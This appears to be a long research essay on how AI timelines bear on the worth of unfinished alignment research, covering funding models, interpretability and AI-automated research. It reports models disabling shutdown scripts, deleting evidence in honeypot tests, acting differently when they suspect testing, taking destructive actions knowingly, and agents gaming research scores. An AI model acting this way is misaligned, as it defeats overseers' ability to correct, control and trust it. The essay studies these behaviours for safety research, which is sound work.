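In the model, it is usually a mistake for people who expect AGI soon to plan as if it will come late. They sometimes argue for doing so because nothing they do could help if it came soon. This can be right if the current chance of success is very low but would rise steeply at a level of preparedness that the funder could reach within a few decades. The discount rate also has to be low, and influence has to be either fairly unimportant or not much more expensive later.

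In Cook and Corlouer's example of such a bet, the median arrival date is 2030, the discount rate is 0.5% and research can largely replace influence. They call alignment "hard" here too, but their curve is twice as steep as in the other hard case and starts from a 0.1% chance of success if AGI arrived immediately. Reaching a 50% chance takes 69 more units of preparedness, about as many as in the other case. But the first unit adds only about 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success, compared with 0.19 in the other case, so the funder gives up almost nothing by neglecting early arrival dates.

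By contrast, a funder who expects AGI around 2050 may do better to spend heavily now if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence is quickly becoming more expensive.

### What the model leaves out

The model has about 40 inputs, and most of the values are guesses. Cook wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". When he replaced nearly all of them with probability distributions, the best constant rate of spending was 4% to 6% a year, close to the lowest figure in the table of nine cases. He warned that the simulation used few samples.

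Some of the inputs are also out of date. More than half of the wealth behind the $4 billion estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the model's publication. A 2030 median was about eight years away then and is about four years away now. So the recommended percentages don't apply to a funder today, although the relationship between difficulty and timing may still hold.

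The model can optionally include a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI arrives when the funder knows the date and can spend heavily. Cook later called this part "subtly problematic", credited the economist Phil Trammell with spotting the problem, and said he had not recomputed it. The spending rates for the nine cases assume no alarm.

Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is how it treats other people's research. Only the funder's own spending adds to preparedness, so the model leaves out safety work that universities would do anyway. If there is a lot of such work, the funder's schedule may make little difference. The funder also can't delay AGI in the model, although delaying it could be one of the main uses of influence.

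The model has only one kind of research, which is its main limitation for choosing between the theorists and the engineers. One setting makes research more expensive as it accumulates, to represent a field that increasingly depends on a few hard problems. But extra money still buys some extra research every year, so this setting can't represent a theory that takes twenty years however much the funder spends. A funder could learn from the model that it should spend quickly, but not whether to spend on the theory or the tools.

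The model also has no outcomes between success and failure. Cook and Corlouer suggest that a more complex version could give some value to near misses. This would matter if, for example, better preparation made a failure less severe as well as less likely, since their curve reflects only the change in likelihood.

### A threshold model of the same choice

A year earlier, Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, had modelled the timing of safety spending with an explicit threshold. If the funder has paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, AGI is safe. If not, everyone dies. Nobody knows how much is enough, and the required spending follows a log-normal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The chance of success after total spending of z is therefore

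Φ(ln(z/m) / σ),

where m is the median requirement, σ is the uncertainty about its logarithm and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

This curve is also S-shaped, but its flat start can be very short. Suppose the median requirement is $10 billion and one standard deviation is a factor of ten. Spending $1 billion then gives a 16% chance of success, and $10 billion gives 50%. The curve is steepest at only about $50 million, and beyond that point each extra dollar adds less than the one before. If one standard deviation is a factor of two, the steepest point is at about $6 billion. Only the second funder has much reason to save up for the steep part. (These numbers are illustrative.)

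Dickens recommends much slower spending than Cook and Corlouer do, at most about 3% a year if the median arrival date is 2050, and 5% a year for the first decade if the median is only ten years away. One reason is that money left over after a good outcome has value in this model, so the funder will accept a slightly higher risk of extinction to keep more of it. A commenter objected that a good outcome would be so valuable that leftover money would hardly matter, and that the funder should maximise the chance of a good outcome.

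An earlier version of the model did that. Its recommended schedule was to spend a much larger share of the money, and sometimes all that remained, in a single decade, usually in or just before the decade of greatest risk. Waiting until then does little harm in the model because Dickens assumes money can buy any amount of research instantly. In Cook and Corlouer's model, diminishing returns within each year would make such a late rush very inefficient.

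A model can favor fast spending without an S-shaped curve, or any success curve. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, assumes only that money becomes useless once AI transforms the world and that a donor who knew the date would give an equal amount each year until then. If the date is equally likely to be five or ten years away, the donor should give 15% of the starting sum in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. If the median date is seven years away and the spread is wider, the donor should begin at about 20% a year. Cook and Corlouer's rates are 25% to 35% when the median is eight years away, though these are averages over several years. A near deadline may therefore explain much of their case for spending quickly, while the payoff curve has more effect on how far the rate should fall if the deadline is later.

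## What unfinished alignment research has been worth

All the payoff curves so far have been assumptions. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, offers some evidence about a real one, because its full goal is far off but AI companies already use some of its partial results. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a network until the network performs well, without anyone writing the rules it follows, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do.

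In a 2023 comment on an online critique of the field, Ryan Greenblatt argued that bottom-up work, which explains small parts of a network and builds up to an understanding of the whole, "probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful". Researchers would have to be able to explain almost any randomly chosen part well enough to account for 90% of what training had put into it. For a model with a trillion parameters, he expected the explanations to fill at least 200,000 pages.

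This is close to a threshold payoff with a very high threshold. Greenblatt made this argument only about bottom-up work. He thought that top-down methods, which look for a high-level property of a model without first explaining its parts, could be useful even if they succeeded much less.

His comment also shows how hard it is to measure a research program's progress. One well-known project explained "curve detectors", the parts of an image-recognition network that respond to curved lines. Greenblatt estimated that the explanation covered about 50% of the work by a common measure of performance, but probably well under 10% of what training had achieved, because the last improvements are much harder to get than the first. A funder using a proportional payoff would give the project at least five times as much credit on the first measure as on the second.

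Later that year, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between Greenblatt and three other researchers, opened with the softer view that current work was very far from useful, but that such research can become useful by slowly growing more powerful. That sounds more like the flat start of an S-shaped payoff curve than a step.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, explaining that progress had been disappointing. Networks store many concepts in overlapping groups of neurons, and when researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which makes the results harder to interpret. Most existing methods also worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act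 on their own. Meanwhile, models had become more interesting to study because they now showed hints of behaviour, such as scheming, that researchers could previously only theorise about.

The team now measures its work with proxy tasks, which let researchers use today's models to test something that will matter for future ones. For example, one group can train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether a second group can find it. Success would be some evidence that people could find hidden goals in more dangerous systems. The team warns that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that only catches a model openly planning to lie would do well on an easy test but miss strategic deception.

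Google DeepMind reached this view partly through its own work on sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that break a model's internal activity into many components, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. The team spent much of 2024 on them, at first measuring how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity. It learned little from those scores about what the technique was good for, and more from tests on practical tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda, says that autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. Simpler methods do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

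Sometimes the simplest method is to read a model's written reasoning and change its instructions, without examining its internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Researchers read its reasoning and concluded that its instructions conflicted, since it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted.

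### The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example of useful partial understanding is an experiment described in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Before releasing the model, Anthropic gave it 100 "honeypot" prompts, invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model learns from company emails that a scan could soon expose its misconduct, and a maintenance window would let it delete the evidence without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the scenarios, while the earlier Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 remarked more than 80% of the time that the scenario looked like a test.

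Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress this suspicion to find out whether it explained the good behaviour. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one stating that the assistant is being tested and one stating that it is having a conversation. The difference between the two sets of activations is a steering vector, and subtracting it from the model's activations should make the model less inclined to treat a scenario as a test. The researchers made four vectors this way and took ten more, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", from a sparse autoencoder.

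Subtracting any of the 14 vectors reduced the model's remarks about testing. Some also made it misbehave. The highest rates were 8–9% of scenarios, and most vectors produced rates of 1–5% or zero. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten randomly chosen autoencoder vectors and saw no misbehaviour, so the effect did not come from just any disturbance to the model.

| Test | Responses that mention a test | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Highest misbehaviour, steered | Misbehaviour, Sonnet 4 |
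| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 results on the same 100 prompts, so luck may have inflated it. The zero result without steering is also uncertain, because a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would still show no failures on 100 prompts about one time in twenty.

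Google DeepMind describes this as an alignment test that broke and that interpretability researchers fixed, and says the model was deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic is more cautious and thinks that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. In one example, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for a misbehaving model and might mean that steering had damaged its reasoning. The vectors might contain something related to ethics as well as testing, although Anthropic considers this less likely. It concludes that the good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests and was partly genuine.

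Much of this was visible without interpretability, since the model had written that it suspected a test. Anthropic used steering to estimate what the model might do without that suspicion. It also used a technique that compares the output probabilities of two models and exaggerates the difference. This technique made remarks about testing more frequent and often earlier, but it did not show how the model would behave if it suspected nothing.

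Nanda concludes that ambitious reverse-engineering contributed nothing here, because the method that worked was a subtraction using a single pair of prompts. That may be a little harsh, since in a second experiment with longer, automated conversations, the autoencoder's "fake or suspicious content" vector was one of at least two that increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. The autoencoder had also helped Anthropic notice that the model's internal signs of suspicion had grown stronger during training.

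### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the original goal a few days after Google DeepMind's announcement. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares full understanding to a programmer's debugger. Without one, a programmer has the program print messages at various points and guesses what is going wrong, learning only a little from each attempt. A debugger can expose several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks researchers will need something similar to tell whether a model is scheming, because its behaviour may fit several explanations.

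He also expects understanding to stay useful longer than techniques that work for unknown reasons. Someone who knows why an alignment method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail on a new kind of AI.

Gao points to real progress since 2022, when researchers used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of a small language model. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Every current technique still scores zero on the field's strictest measures of understanding, and Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible.

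One commenter on Gao's essay thought his goal required a person to hold all the detail of a model in their head, or at least to be able to rule out any hidden structure that might invalidate an answer. The commenter asked how Gao's goal would differ from the pragmatic one if he settled for less.

A critic of the pragmatic approach argued in 2026 that judging research by performance on tasks will gradually displace work that aims at understanding. Research that looks inside models is slow and expensive, and under the new approach it must compete with methods that don't. The critic expects the surviving projects to be those that score well, whether or not they explain anything. The critic's example is the natural language autoencoder, a recent Anthropic method that uses a language model to translate a model's activations into English. The translating model can describe thoughts that the activations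 do not contain, a problem the method's developers acknowledge.

The steering experiment partly supports the critic. It produced a useful number, but Anthropic wrote that it did not yet understand the effect's mechanism. But a proxy task can also test understanding, as the search for a hidden goal does. Anthropic's interpretability researchers depart somewhat from Google DeepMind's advice by following their curiosity first and using objective tasks mainly to check what they have found.

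### Different payoffs or different odds

The two sides disagree less about partial credit than their slogans suggest. Gao thinks even an incomplete understanding of neural networks has some value. He expects that fully explaining GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, would teach researchers how to build an interpretable version of its larger successor. He objects to other kinds of partial research, which he expects to stop working at some point.

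A commenter agreed with him, arguing that developers who use a detection tool to decide which models to keep or how to train them also favour models that the tool cannot read. Developers can slow this down but perhaps not prevent it, so pragmatic tools may only ever be of limited use. The commenter thought ambitious work could still succeed in time, but was judging it by where it might lead after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

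This is a claim about the odds as well as the payoff. Suppose, for illustration, that full understanding would be worth 1, takes ten years, has a 50% chance of being possible and is worth nothing until it is finished. At the running example's arrival rate of 0.1 per year, the ambitious program has an expected value of 0.18. Suppose also that pragmatic tools are worth 0.3 if they still work on the systems that matter and nothing if they don't. The ambitious program is the better choice if the tools have less than about a 61% chance of still working. At an arrival rate of 0.37 per year, roughly the lowest that fits the AI Futures forecasts, that threshold falls to about 4%. Someone could therefore accept everything Gao says about the value of full understanding and still prefer pragmatic work because they expect advanced AI to arrive soon.

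Google DeepMind gives particular weight to the chance that artificial general intelligence will arrive within two to five years. But even if the deadline were twenty years away, it would want research to pay off within about ten, because it thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps and researchers without regular feedback fool themselves. Dario Amodei, who has been more hopeful about finishing in time, wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track, and that it might succeed before models reach "an overwhelming level of power".

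Another exchange in the comments on Google DeepMind's announcement was about the payoff for the whole field. One researcher complained that people in large parts of AI safety no longer even aspire to solve misalignment. He doubted that people could have planned science's most important breakthroughs by asking in advance what they would be good for. The reply was that nothing is likely to "solve" alignment, but incremental work could still greatly reduce the risk. The researcher's view fits a high threshold for the shared safety level, while the reply fits a graded payoff.

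It is also debatable which program deserves credit for the steering experiment. Google DeepMind says the project was not really mechanistic interpretability, since its main result was an application rather than an explanation. If so, the experiment does not refute Greenblatt's 2023 claim, which was about bottom-up work. The main benefit of the years spent on reverse-engineering may have been to train people who were good at working with the insides of models. A funder could count that as partial credit, but it is different from getting value out of 10% of an explanation. The same people might also have gained the skill faster by aiming for it.

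### Partial interpretability in the audits of 2026

Anthropic has continued to use these methods before releasing models. Its February 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6 again examined whether the model behaved differently when it suspected a test. Suppressing that suspicion modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, but had little effect on other tests, according to the results quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic saw two possible explanations. The model might behave worse in real use than in tests, or suspicion might be part of how it recognises misuse anywhere, in which case the suspicion would help in real use too. Zvi thinks it should not be very difficult to find out which is right. He also notes a weakness in the method, which reduced what the model said about being tested without much affecting what it seemed to think.

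Natural language autoencoders are one attempt to read those unspoken suspicions. Anthropic used them in the same audit and reports that they revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. On a separate benchmark, automated investigators were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model when they had access to the method. Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the method found signs of suspicion on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark but in less than 1% of real conversations. The comparison is useful even if the translations are sometimes wrong, as long as they aren't wrong much more often on benchmarks.

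Anthropic then included measurements of unspoken suspicion in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, puts the rate at about 29% of conversations in the main set of behavioural tests. Anthropic found that the later Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its interpretability work indicated that the model was aware at the time that it was breaking the rules. Better instructions would probably help such a model less than they might help a confused one.

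These audits still depend heavily on judgment. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated the model's suspicion of tests and that monitoring its written reasoning would miss anything it left unwritten. Most of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so they might agree because they shared blind spots. The critique claims that Anthropic is sometimes more confident than its methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

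*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that interpretability will probably never provide highly reliable safeguards but should still be part of a safety portfolio. Even if it did nothing to make superintelligence safer, it could be worth doing for its help with the transformative systems that come before. Its payoff is therefore graded, with a maximum well below full value.

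### When unfinished work does harm

The payoff curves so far never fall below zero, but some unfinished work could leave the world worse off than no work at all. Suppose the theorists' program is worth 1 if they finish it and −0.2 if they don't. With a 13.5% chance of finishing, its expected value is

0.135 × 1 − 0.865 × 0.2 = −0.04.

The program breaks even if the loss is about 0.16. A three-year program with the same relative loss would still be worth 0.69, because it would probably finish in time. Harm from unfinished work therefore reduces the value of slow agendas the most, and these also gain the most from partial credit.

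The program's value also depends on when the harm begins. If the theory is harmless until it is half finished and has a value of −0.2 from then until completion, the loss occurs only if the deadline falls between years ten and twenty. The program is then worth 0.09. The dominance test is also invalid when the payoff falls before it rises, because the test applies only if more progress never makes things worse.

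One source of harm is false assurance. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and the developer's precautions would prevent 70% of the resulting disasters, leaving a risk of 3%. A new tool detects 60% of misaligned models. If the developer keeps the precautions as well, the risk falls to 1.2%. If the developer trusts the tool and drops them, it rises to 4%. The same tool can help or harm, depending on what people do with a reassuring result. (The numbers are again invented.)

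Interpretability could produce this kind of reassurance. Evan Hubinger has pointed out that a deceptive model doesn't have to be thinking about deception when researchers examine it. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for a jungle, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for that either, though it might still do so when the chance came. A scan that found no such plan would be accurate, but it wouldn't prove the model safe.

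Safety research can also speed up AI development. If a by-product of the theorists' work brought transformative AI forward by one year, every program in the running example that had not yet started would lose about 10% of its expected value under any payoff curve, just as if it had started a year late. This loss would fall on the whole field, so a calculation of the theorists' own program would not include it. Some critics worry that interpretability speeds up AI development by helping engineers design better models. The evidence was thin when they debated this in 2023. One researcher who had doubted the danger said he knew of only two papers in which interpretability had improved language models' capabilities, both from the same laboratory, though he thought such work might become more common as trial and error grew more expensive.

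The worst possibility is a near miss, in which an AI system with almost the right values might keep people alive in terrible conditions. That could be worse than a system indifferent to them. One participant in an online discussion thought this very unlikely, because researchers would have to make enough progress for AI to care whether humans exist but not enough to solve the rest of the problem. The expected loss is limited if only a narrow range of progress is dangerous. If that range is the last tenth of the theorists' program, which is two years, the deadline has a 3% chance of falling within it. A near miss would then have to be about four and a half times as bad as success is good to cancel the program's expected benefit. People who worry most about extreme suffering may think a near miss is that bad.

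### The dispute over training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano and others developed it partly as a first step towards aligning more capable systems, and it became a standard part of making chatbots. It was unfinished as alignment research because its developers didn't expect it to be enough for systems whose work people can't judge.

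Christiano defended the work in 2023 because he thought researchers had to try basic solutions before they could make much progress on harder problems. He also thought the work had done little to speed up AI, because other methods could achieve much of the same effect and companies would soon have developed this one anyway.

Critics replied that the method had made language models into popular products and so drawn money and competitors to the field. They also warned of false assurance, because a model that learns to please its raters can look well behaved when it isn't. And if people prefer assistants that act on their own initiative, the training will make models act that way.

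The two sides could settle part of this dispute if they knew when companies would otherwise have adopted something similar, but nobody can observe what would have happened if researchers had held the method back. If the method brought transformative AI forward by a year, it would have to raise the value of all later alignment work by about 10.5% to make up for it. If it brought the date forward by a month, less than 1% would be enough.

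### Why use in a product is weak evidence

Nearly every major chatbot is now trained with human feedback, but people still disagree about whether this made the world safer. Adoption doesn't show that a method reduces catastrophic risk, because companies adopt a method if it improves their products, satisfies customers or helps them decide what to release.

The steering experiment is a better example because its purpose was to assess safety. But an audit reduces risk only if somebody acts on it, and it is hard to tell how much this one changed. Anthropic still judged Sonnet 4.5 to be very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet released. It also concluded that it needed more realistic tests, and that conclusion may turn out to be the audit's larger benefit.

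A good safety record would be weak evidence that a tool had reduced the risk of catastrophe, because catastrophes are rare. If the chance of one were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for ten years would be about 90%. A tool that halved the risk would raise this only to about 95%.

This record is also hard to use for choosing a payoff curve, because the curve gives the value of unfinished work when transformative AI arrives, and all the evidence comes from before then. Steering might work well until a model learns to conceal its suspicions, or it might keep working even then, and the results so far fit both possibilities.

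Experiments with known answers come closest to measuring what unfinished alignment research has been worth. When researchers deliberately give a model a hidden goal, they can count how often an investigator finds it and compare methods that need many resources with methods that need few. But such experiments can be easier than the real task. Google DeepMind notes that in one of them, the investigators had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so finding the hidden goal sometimes took little more than a sophisticated text search.

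## Unfinished research continued by AI systems

The deadline models so far assume that work on a research program stops when transformative AI arrives. But such AI could presumably do research too, so a theory that is still unfinished and unusable when it arrives might help whoever completes it. In *Short timelines don't devalue long horizon research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argued that AI could continue research that people had left unfinished. He thinks it is therefore reasonable to prioritise even research that people alone would need decades to make practical.

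Nesov argues that research today adds to the directions that people understand well enough to hand over to AI. They could prompt a capable AI system to develop a half-finished theory. Without one, they would have to rely more on the system's own judgement about what to study. Understanding the subject better helps them direct the system, so Nesov wants as much partial progress as possible in the years or months that remain. He mainly had in mind agent foundations, the mathematical study of how systems with goals reason and make decisions. Interpretability is more likely to be useful soon anyway.

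### The continuation factor

Suppose the theorists' twenty-year program is worth 1 if they finish it before the deadline. If they don't, it is worth hp, where p is their progress and h is a continuation factor, between 0 and 1, for how successfully AI systems carry on the work. At the running example's arrival rate of 0.1 per year, the program's expected value is

0.135 + 0.297h.

The first term is the chance that the theorists finish in time. The 0.297 is their average progress when the deadline interrupts them, counting zero for the cases where they finish. The program is worth 0.165 if h is 0.1 and 0.284 if h is 0.5. (These numbers and the others in the examples below are illustrations, not forecasts.)

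This is the partial-credit formula with h in place of w, so the theorists again overtake the engineers when h reaches about one third. Here, unfinished work gets credit because AI systems may complete it. Both reasons for credit can apply at once. If a funder gives the unfinished theory a partial-credit share of 0.2 for its direct uses, and AI systems have a 20% chance of earning the remaining credit, the combined share is 0.36, which is enough to put the theorists first.

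Making the credit proportional to progress is a guess. Two years of work might instead be enough to define the problem, with any unfinished theory worth 0.5 from then on. The program would then be worth 0.48, but stopping after two years would already be worth 0.41. In that case, Nesov's argument would support starting several theories more than funding twenty years of work on one.

### What has to go right

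For h to be high, five conditions must hold: the AI is trustworthy enough, someone directs it and pays for the computing, people can check the results, the theory is heading in a sound direction, and there is time to finish it before the next danger. If each has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, h is 0.33, almost exactly the switching point. At 60% each, h is 0.08.

Some commenters on Nesov's post rejected the argument's first condition. One wrote that the AI people want as a research assistant is misaligned, and that the argument mostly makes researchers feel better about what they are already doing. Another objected that the argument assumes powerful AI will rarely act on its own initiative. The reply was that systems at the time didn't act on their own initiative, which is harder to say now that research agents work by themselves for days. But the AI may not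 need to be fully aligned, since a system that people could not trust with much power might still do useful mathematics under supervision.

The longest dispute was about who would direct the AI. One commenter warned that AI companies' research agents would probably ignore any theory that company leaders don't respect, so researchers should work on their credibility. Another thought company leaders would matter little because no company had a lasting lead, so researchers could use publicly available models to pursue their own agendas, as they already do.

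Others replied that the companies control the computing power and will keep more of it for themselves once AI can automate research. The optimist pointed out that at least five companies had plenty, and that only one would have to sell access. Another commenter suggested that they might all stop selling it, because a model that was very useful for cyberwarfare would bring lawsuits and political pressure, and one that could run a business might earn its developer more than customers would pay for it. The public might then have to use older models, and if progress was accelerating, a model three months behind the best could be far less capable. How much this would hurt the theorists depends on how much computing their work needs, and the optimist doubted that computing would limit alignment research at all.

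Checking AI systems' research may be harder than paying for it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could make a dangerous system look safe even if no AI is trying to sabotage the research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent testing whether a model is scheming might name its test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model.

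The theorists' program is easier to check in the part that consists of proving theorems, which Bowkis and colleagues give as an example of a "crisp" task, one where success is verifiable. But somebody still has to judge whether a theorem's assumptions are true of real AI systems. That task is "fuzzy" in their terms, because experts may disagree about what counts as success.

The theory may also be wrong. Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter on Nesov's post, asked how sure anyone could be that research on agent foundations is heading in the right direction. If it isn't, giving it to AI systems could entrench bad ideas. He suggested that less but better guidance, perhaps about methods and verification, might be preferable. In the model, h is negative when the research misleads the AI systems. If the theorists' notes are equally likely to help (h = 0.4) or mislead (h = −0.2), the average h is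 only 0.1.

AI systems may be worse than people at moving away from a bad starting point. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared ideas that AI agents generated from a set of papers with the work that people later built on the same papers, and found that the agents' ideas stayed much closer to the originals. AI agents could therefore be reliable at extending an unfinished theory but poor at noticing subtly wrong concepts like those Soares described.

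### How much a head start is worth

The last condition is that there is enough time to finish the research. Suppose transformative AI arrives in year eleven, when the theory needs nine more years of human work, and people then lose control of AI at a constant rate of 1 per year, so they keep control for one year on average. AI systems that work ten times as fast as the theorists would need about eleven months to finish the theory and would have a 41% chance of doing so in time. If they had to start from nothing, they would need two years and have a 14% chance, so the theorists' notes add 27 percentage points.

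The table repeats this calculation for other speeds, assuming the first four conditions hold. The last column is the gain divided by the theorists' progress of 0.55.

| AI speed relative to the theorists | Chance of finishing from the notes | Chance of finishing from nothing | Gain from the notes | Implied h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.09 |
| 10 times | 0.407 | 0.135 | 0.271 | 0.49 |
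| 100 times | 0.914 | 0.819 | 0.095 | 0.17 |

The notes help most when AI is fast enough to finish the theory with them but not without them. At the highest speed, even a complete theory would add only 18 points, because AI would probably have produced one anyway. A funder who credits the theorists with everything AI later builds on their work is therefore counting some results that would have happened without their work.

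AI can't speed up everything. One commenter gave the example of research on ageing, which depends on measurements taken over decades. Collecting that data now will save time later however fast AI becomes. It isn't obvious that the theorists' work has an equivalent, unless Soares is right that some chunks of theory take 25 years whoever works on them. If that applied to AI systems too, they would be too late to finish a half-done chunk.

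The table also treats human and AI work as interchangeable. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* calls this the additive model, in which a problem needs a fixed amount of work and AI will probably do most of it. In the multiplicative model, AI systems do the research but people have to direct and judge it, so the output depends on how well those people understand the subject. The theorists' eleven years would then become more valuable as AI improved. One commenter's experience fits this model. They got useful answers from language models only about things they almost knew already, because on other subjects they couldn't tell a correct answer from the convincing wrong ones that usually came first.

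In reply to the multiplicative model, another commenter thought that better ways of overseeing AI would help a research topic more than expertise in that topic, and would help with everyone's problems at once. On this view, people would only briefly need to supervise AI the way a professor supervises a student before the main obstacle became deploying more powerful systems safely. If so, the engineers' monitoring tools would raise h, an effect the original comparison leaves out. In the two-program example, where the finished theory is worth 100, tools that raised h from 0.1 to 0.3 from year three on would add more than 5 units to the theory's expected value if the engineers finished in time.

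### Short timelines and opportunity cost

Charbel-Raphaël agreed that half a paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but he estimated that short timelines still make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. His estimate doesn't determine h, because the loss also depends on how far the research has got when AI arrives. A tenfold drop from full value would imply an h of about two thirds if transformative AI were certain to come in three years, when the theorists would be 15% done, and an h of 0.2 if it were certain to come in ten years.

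His main objection was that people who work on distant theory are not working on the safety of current systems or on policy. Nesov says his argument doesn't depend on long timelines being likely, and h can be high even when timelines are short. But the ranking of the two programs still depends on the forecast. At the rate of 0.37 per year based on the AI Futures forecasts, the tools are worth 9.9 and the theory is worth 0.06 + 13.4h, so the theory is worth more only if h is above about 0.73. If AI systems could continue unfinished tools as well as unfinished theory, the tools would be worth more at any h.

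Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, because the argument gives theorists a reason to keep doing what they already do. This suspicion makes evidence from outside the debate useful, and several experiments in 2026 tested what AI systems can do with a research problem.

### Experiments on problems with a score

The most successful experiments gave AI agents a score to improve. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes a test of whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it performs as well as it could with ideal training. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

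The best method also worked on maths problems, scoring 0.94, but did less well on coding, scoring 0.47. It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model, though this was an early trial of only one method. Some agents also tried to cheat, including one that found the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and set the strong model to choose that answer.

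*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared their scores. On all ten problems, the model trained with the top method scored better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

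The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison is unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores.

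These results bear on whether people can trust and check automated research. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents tried. In most of these cases, an agent reran an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and none of the 39 became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. The theorists' program has no comparable score for agents to improve.

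### Experiments on open questions

A test by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, comes closer to the theorists' situation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent with six days, $3,000 of model use and no hints about promising approaches. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed the results and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

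The agents did all the engineering and proposed hypotheses similar to the researchers' initial ones. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small datasets. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When other AI systems reviewed the work and found serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of their budget unused. A second model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

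These results may support Nesov's view. The agents could find a plausible direction but could not tell when to repeat a failed test or start again. Theorists who had spent eleven years on a problem could write down which dead ends were real and which ideas deserved another attempt. But the agents also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how many pages to write, so they might not have used such advice well. The study also covered only two questions, so it can't show how often agents would fail on others.

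### Whether a better starting point helps

Nesov's argument needs evidence that AI systems do better research when people have developed an agenda further. In a related comparison in the August study, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs, each from one researcher's idea. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully first and could then improve or abandon it. These runs did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction.

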